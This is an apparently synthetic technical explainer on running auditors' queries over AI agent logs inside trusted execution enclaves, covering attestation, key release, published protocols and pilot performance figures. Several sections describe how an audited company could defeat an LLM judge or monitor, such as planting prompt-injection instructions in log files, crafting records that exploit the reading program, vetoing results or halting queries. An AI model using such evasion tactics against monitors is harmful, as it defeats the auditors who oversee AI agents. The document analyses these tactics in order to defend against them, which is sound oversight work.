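# Running an auditor's queries on AI agent logs inside confidential computing enclaves

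## Agent logs, auditors and trusted hardware

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools to, for example, search a database, send a payment, edit a file or start another agent. An agent log is the record of one such run. The auditor is whoever wants to check these logs, for instance to find out whether an agent stayed within its permissions, and may be a regulator, a customer or an independent assessor. The log holder is the company that runs the agents and stores their logs. A query is the check itself, which can be ordinary program code or a question that a language model answers after reading the log.

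Log holders have good reasons not to hand their logs over. They can instead run the auditor's query where the logs are stored, inside a part of a processor that neither side can read or alter, and release only the result. The processor signs a statement about the code it ran, and the auditor can check that signature remotely.

### What an agent log contains

In the companion report on agents to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a document on AI safety research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say developers should record inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. They say developers should also record the model's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. A complete log will normally also show when each step happened and who approved it.

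Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The log of a single run might contain the customer's complaint, the model's reasoning about whether the complaint is plausible, a request to the payment system with a name and an account number, the system's reply, and a manager's approval. An auditor may only want to know whether any agent paid out more than 500 euros without approval, but to find out, a person or a program has to go through the payment records of every run.

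Much of this material is sensitive. The customer's message is personal data. The reasoning and the instructions to the model reveal how the company built its agent, which a competitor would like to know. Tool calls can contain credentials, which often give access to more than one system. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 45.6% for organisations that run their agents on shared API keys, which programs use as passwords with each other. Shared keys also make the auditor's work harder, because a record that shows only the key does not show which agent used it. Bengio and colleagues report that Google, in its guidance on agents, treats the log as a target for attackers in its own right and asks operators to secure it separately.

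### The dispute over access

The log holders therefore have real grounds for objecting. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the same reluctance among owners of AI systems generally and accepts their concerns about user privacy, system security and intellectual property as valid. Outside researchers have obtained access in some cases, but usually through lengthy legal agreements, visits to a secure facility or tight limits on the questions they may ask. These arrangements are hard to repeat for many companies every year.

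The company could instead run the check itself and send the auditor a summary. The auditor would then have to trust that the company searched all the records, ran the agreed check, and reported the actual result. A company with a bad result to hide could fail to do any of these without the auditor being able to tell from the summary. Beers and Toner mention two such tactics, deleting a model's logs and swapping the audited model for another, and list protection against them among the features that future systems could include.

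Existing law addresses parts of the problem. The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*), and providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months (*Art. 19 AI Act*, reprinted by DATUREX). The amending regulation applies these duties from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that fall under the product legislation in Annex I (Council of the EU, 2026). In the United States, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, SB 315) requires large developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary, though the developer may insist on review at its own premises and restrict copying. The audit concerns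 compliance with the Illinois Act's section on safety frameworks, so it includes agent logs only where the auditor needs them for that purpose.

### Sending the query to the data

In a code-to-data audit, the auditor sends a query to the logs and receives an answer instead of the logs themselves, as is usual. Beers and Toner describe one such workflow, which the nonprofit OpenMined built around its open-source library PySyft. A researcher proposes a question remotely, the system's owner approves it, and the researcher receives the answer without learning anything else about the owner's systems.

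Requiring the owner's approval protects the owner, who can refuse a query that would copy out customer records, but it also lets the owner block queries that might produce unwelcome results. Beers and Toner acknowledge this and suggest legislation as a backstop, to prevent a company from refusing important research merely because it would rather not know the result.

In its simplest form, code-to-data doesn't solve the auditor's main problem, which is getting evidence of what the company's server did. If the query runs on that server, the company can still run something else and send back a number that suits it. Cryptography can provide this evidence in principle. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, can show that a particular model produced a particular output, but it slows the model down by several orders of magnitude, according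 to Gloria Z (2026) in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. She also reads the research as favouring hardware over fully homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing directly on encrypted data. Trusted hardware is therefore the practical candidate for a query that has to pass thousands of log records through a language model.

### How the hardware shields a computation

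On an ordinary server, whoever administers the machine can read what runs on it. The processor's cores do the computing, but most of the data sits in separate memory chips. Software runs in layers of privilege, and applications have the least. The kernel, the core of the operating system, manages the memory of all applications. Rented machines usually also have a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones and, in a standard set-up, can read the memory of each.

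A trusted execution environment (TEE) takes this power away. It is a part of a processor that runs code and holds data out of reach of the rest of the machine, and one running instance of it is an enclave. Designers use two mechanisms, often together:

- Memory isolation. The hardware refuses access to certain regions of memory. Arm's TrustZone, an early design, divides memory into two "worlds" and blocks access to the secure one.
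- Memory encryption. The processor encrypts data before it leaves for the memory chips and decrypts it on return. The keys stay in hardware registers that no software can read, whatever its privilege.

The hypervisor continues to allocate memory and pass data to disks and other devices, but the data it handles is encrypted. As Gloria Z notes, it can still observe the access pattern (which parts of memory the enclave touches and when). Protection against physical attacks is also limited. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a commercial firm's claim that enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access, but laboratory attacks have contradicted this claim.

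### Measurement, quote and certificate chain

Shielding alone would be of little use to an auditor, who cannot see what code is running inside the enclave. The hardware therefore computes a hash of the code, called a measurement, when the code loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure computes from data of any length. Changing a single character in the code gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write another program with the same one.

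A computer starts in stages: firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel, and the kernel starts the application. In a measured boot, each stage adds to a register that holds the running result:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(next component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two items end to end. Each value is computed from the one before it, so software that loads late can add to the register but cannot set it to an arbitrary value. If the shop in the earlier example replaced the agreed query with one that skips unapproved refunds, the final value would differ from the one the auditor expects.

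The measurement covers the code and settings present at the start, but not the logs the query reads afterwards, unless the query hashes them and includes the hash in its output. An enclave can therefore run the right check on a doctored log and still produce a valid measurement.

To prove to a remote party what an enclave runs, the processor puts the measurement into a report with details of its own hardware and firmware, and signs it. The signed report is called a quote, and the whole process is called attestation. The manufacturer places a unique secret in each chip. A chain of certificates based on this secret, each certifying the next key, links the key that signs quotes to the vendor's root key. Gloria Z notes that without this chain, one knows only that some key signed the hash.

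An auditor who receives a quote has four things to check:

1. The certificates lead from the signing key to the root key that the vendor publishes.
2. The signature on the report is valid under the signing key.
3. The hardware and firmware versions in the report have no known flaw that would undermine the result.
4. The measurement equals the value that the auditor computed from the agreed code.

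The last check requires agreed code to compute from. Attestation establishes which program ran, but not whether the program is a good one. Gloria Z gives the example of a service whose users can verify exactly what software it runs, but must still find out whether that software protects their data or retains all of it. In a log audit, both sides have to read the query. The log holder checks whether it could leak records, and the auditor checks whether it could miss relevant ones.

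The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. It includes the chip, its firmware, the software inside the enclave and, in practice, the vendor's safeguarding of its root key.

### Releasing keys and storing data

Attestation also protects the log holder, by controlling when decryption keys are released. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how this works for a company running its model on somebody else's machines. The model arrives encrypted. When the enclave needs the key, a small program inside it sends an outside key broker evidence about the hardware and the software loaded in the enclave. If the evidence matches the broker's policy, the broker releases the key into the enclave's protected memory, so the machine's operator never holds the model in readable form.

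The same steps work for logs. The log holder stores them encrypted and instructs the broker to release the key only to an enclave with the agreed measurement. An auditor who wants to keep the query secret can encrypt it in the same way, but the log holder then needs some other assurance that the query is harmless. The broker must also verify that it is answering the enclave and not someone who copied an old quote. For this reason, the enclave usually generates a fresh key pair and has the public key, or its hash, included in the quote. Only that enclave can decrypt what the broker encrypts with the public key.

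An enclave loses the contents of its memory when it stops. Data that must be kept between runs, such as the number of queries an auditor has used, needs sealed storage. In the classic form, the processor derives an encryption key from a secret in the chip and the identity of the enclave's code. The enclave encrypts its data with this key and stores the ciphertext on an ordinary disk. Only the same code on the same chip can derive the key again. Operators of larger enclaves often get a similar effect by having an outside broker supply the disk key after each successful attestation.

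Sealing keeps the data secret and shows whether anyone has altered it, but not whether it is current. The machine's operator controls the disk and can perform a rollback by returning last month's file, which decrypts correctly because it was once genuine.

### Kinds of enclave

The products on the market differ mainly in how much software one enclave holds and in who stands behind the signature.

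| Product | What one enclave holds | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | A single process | Intel |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine (a "trust domain") | Intel |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine (an "SEV guest") | AMD |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from a rented Amazon server | Amazon |
| NVIDIA confidential mode | Work on a GPU, under the control of a confidential virtual machine | NVIDIA, together with the maker of the CPU |

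Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) are the oldest of these. The enclave is one process and excludes the operating system, which keeps the TCB small, but early versions had little memory and developers had to write software specially for them. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) protect a complete virtual machine, including its operating system. This confidential virtual machine runs ordinary software with few or no changes, but the parties also have to review, measure and trust a full operating system. A query that counts unapproved payments would fit easily into SGX, whereas an existing log database with its search tools is much easier to move into a confidential virtual machine.

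AWS Nitro Enclaves are a special case because Amazon provides the isolation with its own hypervisor and hardware in its own data centres. A log holder who rents such a machine has no physical access to it, which should reassure the auditor. But Amazon both operates the machine and signs the statement about what ran on it, so the auditor and the log holder depend on one company for both.

Many audit questions, such as whether an agent misled a customer, have no simple test and require someone to read the logs. An auditor may give this task to an LLM judge, a language model that reads log records and answers the question. Large models need GPUs, and the CPU's memory protection does not cover a GPU's cores or memory. NVIDIA's confidential mode, available on the H100 and later chips, extends the protection to the GPU. According to Gloria Z, each GPU has its own identity and attestation chain,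 and a component on the chip measures the firmware. When the confidential virtual machine on the CPU starts, it fetches the GPU's attestation. The CPU and GPU encrypt the traffic between them, so a device tapping the connection picks up only ciphertext. A remote party can receive the CPU and GPU attestations together.

The GPU mode depends on a protected program on the CPU, which loads the model, feeds it the log records and collects the answers. If the host could read or alter that program, the encrypted GPU would process the wrong records. An audit with an LLM judge therefore has to rely on two vendors' signatures, or at least on two separate designs. Gloria Z considers GPU support less mature than CPU support and points out that frontier models are too large for a single TEE. An auditor who wants a very capable judge would need several linked enclaves and a way to verify all of them.

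### The parties and what they fear

NVIDIA attributes the commercial demand for this technology to distrust among three parties. The model owner fears that the machine's operator will steal the model. The operator fears that a customer's program contains malicious code. The data owner fears both of the others, since the operator might read the data during processing and the model owner might misuse or leak it.

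A log audit involves similar parties with different interests. The log holder fears that a query will extract customer data or trade secrets through an answer that looks harmless. The auditor fears false logs, a substituted query and an invented result. The auditor may also want to keep the query confidential. Beers and Toner observe that a company which knows the test questions in advance can train its model on them, and a company that knows an auditor's query could similarly alter the relevant records beforehand. If the LLM judge is a proprietary model, its owner will want to protect the weights. The customers and employees who appear in the logs have the most to lose from a leak, but they normally take no part in arranging the audit.

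The host is whoever operates the machine on which the enclave runs. In ordinary cloud computing, the host is a third party such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The enclave protects the customer's secrets from the host, which has little to gain from reading them and would risk losing a large business if anyone found out. Confidential computing is largely designed and marketed for this situation.

In a log audit, the host may be the audited company itself, which already has the logs in its data centre and wants to avoid moving them elsewhere. The protection must then prevent the host from changing the query, feeding it selected records or forging the signature on the result. Hiding the logs from the host is pointless because it wrote them. This host owns the machine, can open the case, has as much time as it likes, and may face a penalty if the true result comes out. If it extracted the signing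 key from a single chip, it could produce valid-looking quotes for computations that never took place.

Gloria Z is more optimistic that commercial uses of enclaves can carry over to oversight. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil have published designs for AI services that process users' messages in enclaves, so that the provider can prove it does not see them. The user's software verifies the attestation and then opens an encrypted channel to the enclave, and she argues that an auditor would do much the same. She expects commercial demand to pay for a good part of the necessary engineering. The comparison is convincing for the mechanics but weaker for the incentives, because a provider of private chat earns money when the proof is sound, while an audited company may be better off when it is not. She is also cautious about present hardware, and regards the difficulty of auditing the chips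 themselves as the biggest problem.

A host can also cheat without breaking the enclave's protections, by stopping a query. NVIDIA states that its architecture does not cover availability, since an operator can always refuse to start a workload or terminate it. For a cloud customer this means an outage, but an audited company could let a query run, guess from its behaviour that the answer will be unfavourable, and switch the machine off. The auditor would then receive no result rather than a false one, and could not easily tell a deliberate interruption from a crash.

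The choice of host therefore determines who has to rely most heavily on the hardware. If the log holder hosts the machine, the auditor bears the risk of physical tampering. If the auditor hosts it, the log holder bears that risk, because the auditor has the encrypted logs and would like to read them. If a cloud company or another third party hosts it, neither side has physical access, but the log holder must agree to send encrypted logs there and each side must trust the host not to help the other.

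## Protocol designs, from the auditor's query to a signed result

Suppose a company's AI agents ran 1,000,000 sessions in January 2026. In 12 of them, an agent sent data without approval to a server that was not on the company's approved list. The auditor wants to find out whether any such session exists. The company is both the log holder and the host, and it runs the query on an AMD SEV-SNP machine in its own data centre. On 2 February 2026 the enclave signs an answer, which should be "true".

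### Agreeing on the query

Both sides first have to turn the question into something a program can check, which is easier when the log has fixed fields. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of open agent systems, gives a sample entry for a single tool call. It identifies the session, the plan the agent was following, the call itself and the capability token, a credential that permits a particular action. Labels show where the data came from and where it went next. With such fields, the January question becomes:

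answer = true if some session contains a tool call c such that c sent data out, destination(c) is not in A, and no human approval of c came before it

Here A is the approved list. The parties have to settle which tools count as sending data, which version of A applied on which day, and whether general permission a manager gave in the morning covers a tool call made that afternoon. They also have to decide what the program does with a record it cannot parse. It should stop with an error, because if it skipped such records, the log holder could hide a session by damaging its record.

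The sample entry contains hashes of the parameters and outputs instead of the raw content, to limit the personal data in the log. The January query would not work on such entries unless the destination had its own field, because nobody can read an address from a hash, even though a hash can confirm a guess at the complete original.

### Building and measuring the image

The query and the list A go into an image with an operating system and the software that reads the log. If the log holder sends the auditor a finished image, the auditor can later confirm that this image ran, but not what it does. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) concludes that attestation alone gives users too little evidence unless they build and install the whole software stack above the TEE themselves and the hardware is correct and open to review.

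The usual remedy is a reproducible build. Both sides compile the same source code into bit-for-bit identical images, and each computes the expected measurement M. On SEV-SNP, the measurement covers the virtual machine's initial memory contents. The initial code must therefore contain the expected hash of every program it loads later and reject anything else.

### Attestation and key release

When the virtual machine starts, it generates a fresh key pair, pk (public) and sk (secret). The auditor and the log holder each send it a nonce, a random number that they use only once. AMD's attestation report has a 64-byte field that software in the virtual machine can fill, and the enclave writes this hash into it:

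H(pk ‖ nonce of the auditor ‖ nonce of the log holder)

The hardware's signature then covers M, the public key pk and both nonces, so neither side can mistake an old quote for a new one. The auditor and the log holder each check the quote to confirm that the enclave will run the agreed query and nothing else. All messages between the auditor and the enclave pass through the log holder's network, so the auditor encrypts its messages to pk and accepts only replies signed with sk.

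The log holder now uses pk to encrypt the key to its stored log and sends the encrypted key to the enclave. This prevents a different image, such as one that forwards records to the auditor, from obtaining the key.

### Loading, running, filtering and signing

The enclave reads the log in blocks, decrypts them and computes a hash h of the whole log. It has to hash and query each block in the same pass, because if it read the log again for the query, the host could supply different data the second time.

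The hash is most useful if the auditor already has one to compare it with. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes that a company give the verifier signed hashes of its evidence and keep the plaintext. The verifier can later challenge the company to enter the plaintext, or a random part of it, into a secure environment that discloses only what both sides agreed to. In the January case, the log holder could hand over a hash every night, and the enclave would stop if the records did not match it. The hashes would not show whether the log was complete when the company hashed it.

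The query goes through all the sessions and finds 12 matches. A short output filter then lets only "true", "false" or "error" through, so the auditor does not learn how many sessions there were or which ones. The enclave signs the result:

signed result = Sign_sk(M ‖ h ‖ nonce of the auditor ‖ "true")

The auditor stores this with the quote, which connects pk to M. The date of the run needs separate evidence, because the host can set the enclave's clock. The auditor's nonce shows that the run began after the auditor sent the nonce. To establish the latest possible date, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) uses a timestamp from an outside authority, which confirms that a record existed by a certain time.

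### Agentic Witnessing

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, replaces the fixed query with an LLM judge that explores the data and answers the auditor's questions. He tested the idea on source code but lists logs among the material it could cover. In his paper, "Auditor" is the name of the judge, and the outside party is the "Verifier". A session runs as follows:

1. The log holder signs a session ticket T. It contains a random 256-bit number, the time, the log holder's public key and two limits, for example 40 questions per session and 50 requests for data per question.
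2. The enclave starts and produces a quote that ties its new public key to its measurement. The log holder checks this quote and sends the ticket.
3. The enclave produces another quote, this time over its measurement, its public key, the ticket and its network address. This ties the limits to one particular enclave.
4. The log holder hashes every file, makes a list of the file names and hashes, and hashes the list. It signs this corpus hash and sends it to the enclave with the list.
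5. The auditor checks the quote from step 3 and sends questions. The judge lists, searches and reads files with tools that the log holder provides, and answers True, False, Unsure or Error, without an explanation.

The enclave and the log holder both keep a hash chain of their exchanges:

H_0 = H(H_corpus ‖ T)

H_i = H(H_{i-1} ‖ q_i ‖ a_i)

Here q_i is the judge's i-th request for data and a_i is the log holder's reply. Each side signs the latest value whenever it sends a message, so neither can later deny or change what it sent. The enclave also checks each file against its hash in the list and aborts the audit if they don't match.

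Once the judge reaches a verdict, the enclave sends it to the log holder with the latest chain value. The log holder countersigns both, along with the question count and the token that admitted the auditor. The enclave then signs the countersignature together with the question to give the auditor a public attestation. At the end of the session, the enclave also produces a private proof containing all questions, exchanges and reasoning, encrypted with the log holder's public key. The auditor and the log holder each receive a copy, but only the log holder can decrypt it, for instance to defend itself in court.

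The countersignature gives the log holder a veto, because the log holder sees the verdict before signing. If the judge found a forbidden transfer in the January log, the log holder could refuse to sign, and the auditor would receive no attestation. The contract would have to treat a refusal as an adverse finding.

The log holder could also attempt prompt injection by planting instructions in its files for the judge to overlook violations. Rowstron concedes that this might succeed and relies on deterrence, since the log holder has to plant the text before the audit starts and the hash chain records the judge reading it. He also suggests asking the judge whether the files contain such instructions. But the full record of the exchange is in the log holder's archive and in a proof that only the log holder can decrypt, so an auditor who suspects an attack needs a court or a contractual right to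 see it.

Another weakness is that the judge depends on a search tool that runs on the log holder's side, outside the enclave. If an auditor is looking for 12 sessions in a million and each session is one file, a judge that opened 50 files at random would have a chance of about 50 × 12 / 1,000,000, or 0.06%, of finding one of the 12. Rowstron points out that the judge can catch a dishonest search if it later requests a file that the results should have included, but it would have no reason to request the 12 sessions if nothing it had read mentioned them. For a log audit, the search index would therefore have to be inside the enclave.

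The judge can be a small model inside the enclave or a larger one that the enclave calls over the internet, using an access key from the log holder. In the second case, the larger model's provider sees parts of the log, and the quote does not cover that model.

### Auditor-in-a-box

*Auditor in a box*, a 2026 post with a working prototype, has both sides write and sign a plan that specifies the inputs, every step of the computation and what may leave the enclave. Some steps are short Python programs, and both sides sign their exact text. In other steps, a named open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) answers a question that must comply with written rules. According to the companion paper, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, the enclave never evaluates a query outside the agreed scope, and changing the scope requires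 new signatures from both parties.

The post includes a sample plan for an AI lab that wants to know what share of a user's conversations is about work. An input filter rejects the lab's question if it doesn't fit the monitoring policy. A model then classifies the conversations. An output filter uses fixed patterns to look for personal data, withholds groups smaller than three, and checks the result against the policy. The lab then sees only totals. In the January case, the input filter could accept a question about unapproved transfers and reject one about customers' names.

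The design also changes how the lab stores logs. The enclave generates a key pair, seals the private key to its own program on that chip, and publishes the public key with its attestation. The lab encrypts each conversation with the public key as it takes place and keeps only the ciphertext. The lab therefore cannot read its stored logs, and can get answers about them only within the plan it signed with its customer.

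An audit reverses this arrangement, because the log holder is the party under examination and normally keeps a readable copy for its own work. Encryption does not show that a record is genuine, since anyone with the public key can encrypt an invented one. The auditor would still need hashes that the log holder handed over earlier. Sealing also complicates maintenance. A security patch changes the image's measurement, and the new image can open the old logs only if the two sides have agreed on how to pass on the key.

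Open weights let both sides inspect the judge model, but they also let the log holder test text on its own copy until it finds some that deceives the model. The post suggests naming several models in the plan and having the enclave pick one at random. Each side could also add a filter against prompt injection that the other cannot inspect, provided the filter can only read the data and return a few bits.

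### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for safety benchmarks, in which a model provider wants to hide its weights and an auditor wants to hide the test. As in the January procedure, ordinary program code controls the audit. The enclave generates a key pair and publishes an attestation of the public key. After checking the attestation, the provider uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and data. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents malicious code from interfering with the rest of the enclave. The test returns a single aggregated result R. The enclave publishes R and an attestation in a transparency log, a public record that people can add to but not delete from, and then shuts down.

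The paper's text and pseudocode differ on what the enclave attests. In the text, the attestation ties the model and the test to R, but in the pseudocode it covers only the hashes of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes R separately. If an implementation followed the pseudocode, a host could present a different score with a genuine attestation. Adding R to the attested data prevents this, and the paper's protocol for user sessions already does the same with the model's responses. Schnabl and colleagues also leave out protection against replayed messages, which they say a real system needs.

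For a log audit, the encrypted log would replace the model and the query would replace the benchmark. When members of the public later use an audited model, an enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the audit record, so the provider cannot have one model tested and serve another. A log audit lacks this check because nobody uses the log afterwards in a way that would reveal a substitution. The log holder therefore has to commit to its records while it is creating them.

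The output also needs more care than a benchmark score, which summarises hundreds of answers. The January answer could depend on one session and reveal something about the customer in it. A public register is suitable for a model's score but perhaps not for a finding about a company's operations. If it isn't, the enclave could publish a hash of the result and send the result itself to the auditor.

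### Ordinary code or an LLM judge

Ordinary code suits the January question well. It checks every session, gives the same answer each time, and both sides can read it. But it depends on what the log fields record. If a manager approved a transfer by writing "fine, go ahead" in a chat, a program that looks for an approval record will report a violation. A language model can read the chat and recognize the approval, which is Rowstron's main argument for his design.

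An LLM judge also makes mistakes, and their number grows with the size of the log. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent sessions, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms in January, and the answer to "does any such session exist?" would be "true" whether or not the 12 were there. Even with an error rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean month would be about 63%. Combining code with the judge works better for this kind of question. The code selects from the million sessions those that sent data to an unapproved server, and the judge reads only those to see whether somebody gave permission.

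When a model acts as judge, the measurement, or a hash in the signed result, should also cover the model's weights, prompt and sampling settings, because changing any of them can change the answer.

### Secret queries and inspected queries

The auditor's wish to keep the query secret conflicts with the log holder's wish to inspect it, and the published designs strike different balances:

| Design | Who can read the query before it runs | What limits a harmful query |
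|---|---|---|
| Rowstron | The auditor, unless the parties add an approval step | Four possible answers and a cap on questions |
| *Auditor in a box* | Both sides read the plan; the enclave checks each query against it | Input and output filters |
| Schnabl and colleagues | The auditor and a regulator, who agree on the test | A sandbox and one aggregated result |

Small outputs reduce the log holder's risk but do not remove it. An auditor can still use a secret yes-or-no query to find out whether a particular firm is a customer, or whether the company is working on a particular product. The auditor's questions are not fully secret either. In Rowstron's protocol, the log holder serves every file the judge requests and can often guess the question from the requests. The private proof later gives the log holder the full list of questions.

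Bicakci's design for AI scoring of grant applications keeps the scoring rubric secret from applicants because they might write to suit it. When the funding agency adopts its policy, it publishes a signed manifest with the hashes of the model, rubric and prompt template. Outsiders can then verify that the agency used the same hidden rubric throughout. Bicakci recommends that an independent body look after the manifest, since the agency has a conflict of interest. An auditor could publish the hash of a secret query in the same way. The log holder would then know that the auditor had not replaced the query, but not whether it was harmless.

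Having the log holder commit to its records before it sees the query resolves much of the conflict over keeping the query secret. If the log holder hands over the hashes of all January records by 1 February and the auditor reveals the query afterwards, the log holder can read the query but can no longer change the records without the auditor noticing. Secrecy then matters mainly for later audits, because the log holder now knows what the auditor looks for and could have its agents write their February records differently. If the log holder objects to the query on privacy grounds, someone both sides accept, such as a regulator, would have to decide whether the objection is genuine.

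### What the signature proves

On the evening of 2 February, the auditor has a quote, a signed result and a timestamp. If AMD's hardware worked correctly and its signing keys remained secret, these show that a virtual machine with measurement M started on a genuine AMD processor and held the key sk. They also show that software in this machine signed the answer "true" for data with the hash h, after the auditor sent its nonce and before the time in the timestamp. Anyone can recompute M from the source code and see which query the image contained.

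The measurement describes the software as it was at launch. *EXIA* (Huang, Kao and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attack that corrupts an enclave's memory after launch can break its guarantees without launch-time attestation detecting it. In a log audit, the party being audited supplies the input, so it could craft a record that exploits a bug in the program reading the log, takes control of that program and makes it sign "false" with the genuine key.

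The hash h identifies the data but does not prove that the data is the true and complete record of January. The signature also does not establish whether A was a sensible list or whether the query was a good version of the auditor's question. With an LLM judge, the verdict itself is also uncertain. Bicakci stresses that results from a poor or biased model pass attestation just as easily as results from a good one.

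The proof convinces only those who trust the chip's manufacturer. Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, in *Confidential Computing Proofs*, find enclaves easier to use with existing code than zero-knowledge proofs, but say that having to trust the hardware may be unacceptable for some applications. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several vendors' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. But every additional machine holds the confidential data, and a flaw in any one of them could expose it.

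The auditor also needs to trust the hardware more when the answer is "false" than when it is "true". A company has little reason to forge a "true" that incriminates it, so the auditor can take that answer seriously even with doubts about the machine. The auditor can rely on a "false" only if the log was complete, the query was correct, the program ran without interference and the hardware was sound.

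## Prototypes and pilots, and what they measured

Since 2024, several groups have built working systems of this kind. Most used the enclave to test an AI model rather than to search a log. Their speed and cost figures still apply to audits that use an LLM judge, because the judge is also a model running in an enclave. Their experience of getting two organisations to agree on a computation is less applicable, because a log holder under audit has more reasons to object.

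### Two organisations and one enclave

In 2024, OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic tried out an evaluation designed to hide the model from the institute and the test from Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the enclave, which ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on an AMD SEV-SNP processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The trial used GPT-2, a small public language model, in place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public dataset of biology questions, in place of the institute's confidential tests.

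Each side also supplied a mock version of its asset, with invented content in the same format. A researcher could write the evaluation code using the mock versions, and both sides then reviewed and signed the code before the enclave ran it on the real assets. In a log audit, the log holder could similarly give the auditor a few hundred invented sessions, with the same fields as its real log, to test the query on.

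The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everybody on one call. Transferring the data, computing and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. The participants spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. Preparation and approval would probably take much longer with real logs, because the pilot used only five rows of public biology questions, and disclosing them would have harmed nobody. Some participants found that the process showed them too much technical detail and asked for something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser. The pilot also left the model's architecture visible to the researcher.

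OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 test missed the central goal because both assets were public. In a second pilot, both the model and the prompts were private. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. AVERI, a research institute for AI verification, used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark maintained by the MLCommons consortium. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

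Here the two sides may also want to hide parts of their code, which conflicts with the rule that everyone reads the code first. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each side black out passages and that the enclave let these passages call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out. In a log audit, this would let the auditor hide part of the query from the log holder, although the result could still reveal something.

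Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators' prompts were on a machine owned by the company they wanted to hide them from, much as in an audit on the log holder's own server. Trask, Messing and colleagues base the guarantee on the assumption that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer have too little incentive to collude. That assumption is plausible for a set of safety prompts, but less so where the host faces a fine if the true result comes out.

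### How much slower a model runs in an enclave

Both groups cite a slowdown of less than 5% for GPU enclaves, but neither measured it in the pilots. The 2026 paper takes the figure from a 2023 post on NVIDIA's developer blog.

Schnabl and colleagues measured their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, using four processor cores and no GPU. It ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, each compressed to about 4 bits to save memory. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which covered answering multiple-choice questions, summarising news and responding to toxic messages. They compared the results with those of the compressed model on four cores outside an enclave and the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. Speeds are given in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes.

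| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Generating each token took about 11% longer in the enclave than on the same number of cores without one. The price more than doubled because the enclave needed a larger machine and used only half of that machine's cores. The lack of a GPU slowed generation far more, since the GPU was about 110 times as fast.

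Schnabl and colleagues report that their prototype costs 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but by their own prices this is the ratio for the processor without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12). With the enclave, the cost is $5.80, about 48 times that of the GPU. The lower accuracy has more to do with compression and formatting than with the enclave. Excluding answers that the scoring program could not read raises accuracy from 51.4% to 57.4%.

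Schnabl and colleagues (2025) expected an enclave with a GPU to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. Later measurements show much lower overhead. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports on a trial in which Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs in enclaves from the company Tinfoil. Schnabl and colleagues had listed the lack of support for several GPUs as a limit of the technology. McCann-Sayles and Verma write on behalf of Tinfoil, which sells this service, so independent confirmation would be welcome.

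Pour Demain wanted to show that an auditor could question a model and also examine its internal activations, the intermediate values it computes for each token, without obtaining the weights. It used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK institute that attaches small programs ("hooks") to the model's layers. With the hooks, the model ran 33 to 38% slower in the enclave than in the same set-up without confidential computing. In ordinary serving, the slowdown for GLM-5.1 was 6.7%.

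The difference comes from the connection between the processor and the GPU. The GPU computes at nearly full speed in confidential mode, but everything that passes between it and the processor must be encrypted. Normally the serving software records the hundreds of instructions needed for one token and has the GPU replay them on a single command. The hooks cannot run during a replay, so the software must send each instruction separately, and encryption adds time to each one. An LLM judge that only reads log records and writes an answer needs no hooks, so 6.7% is the more relevant figure for a log audit.

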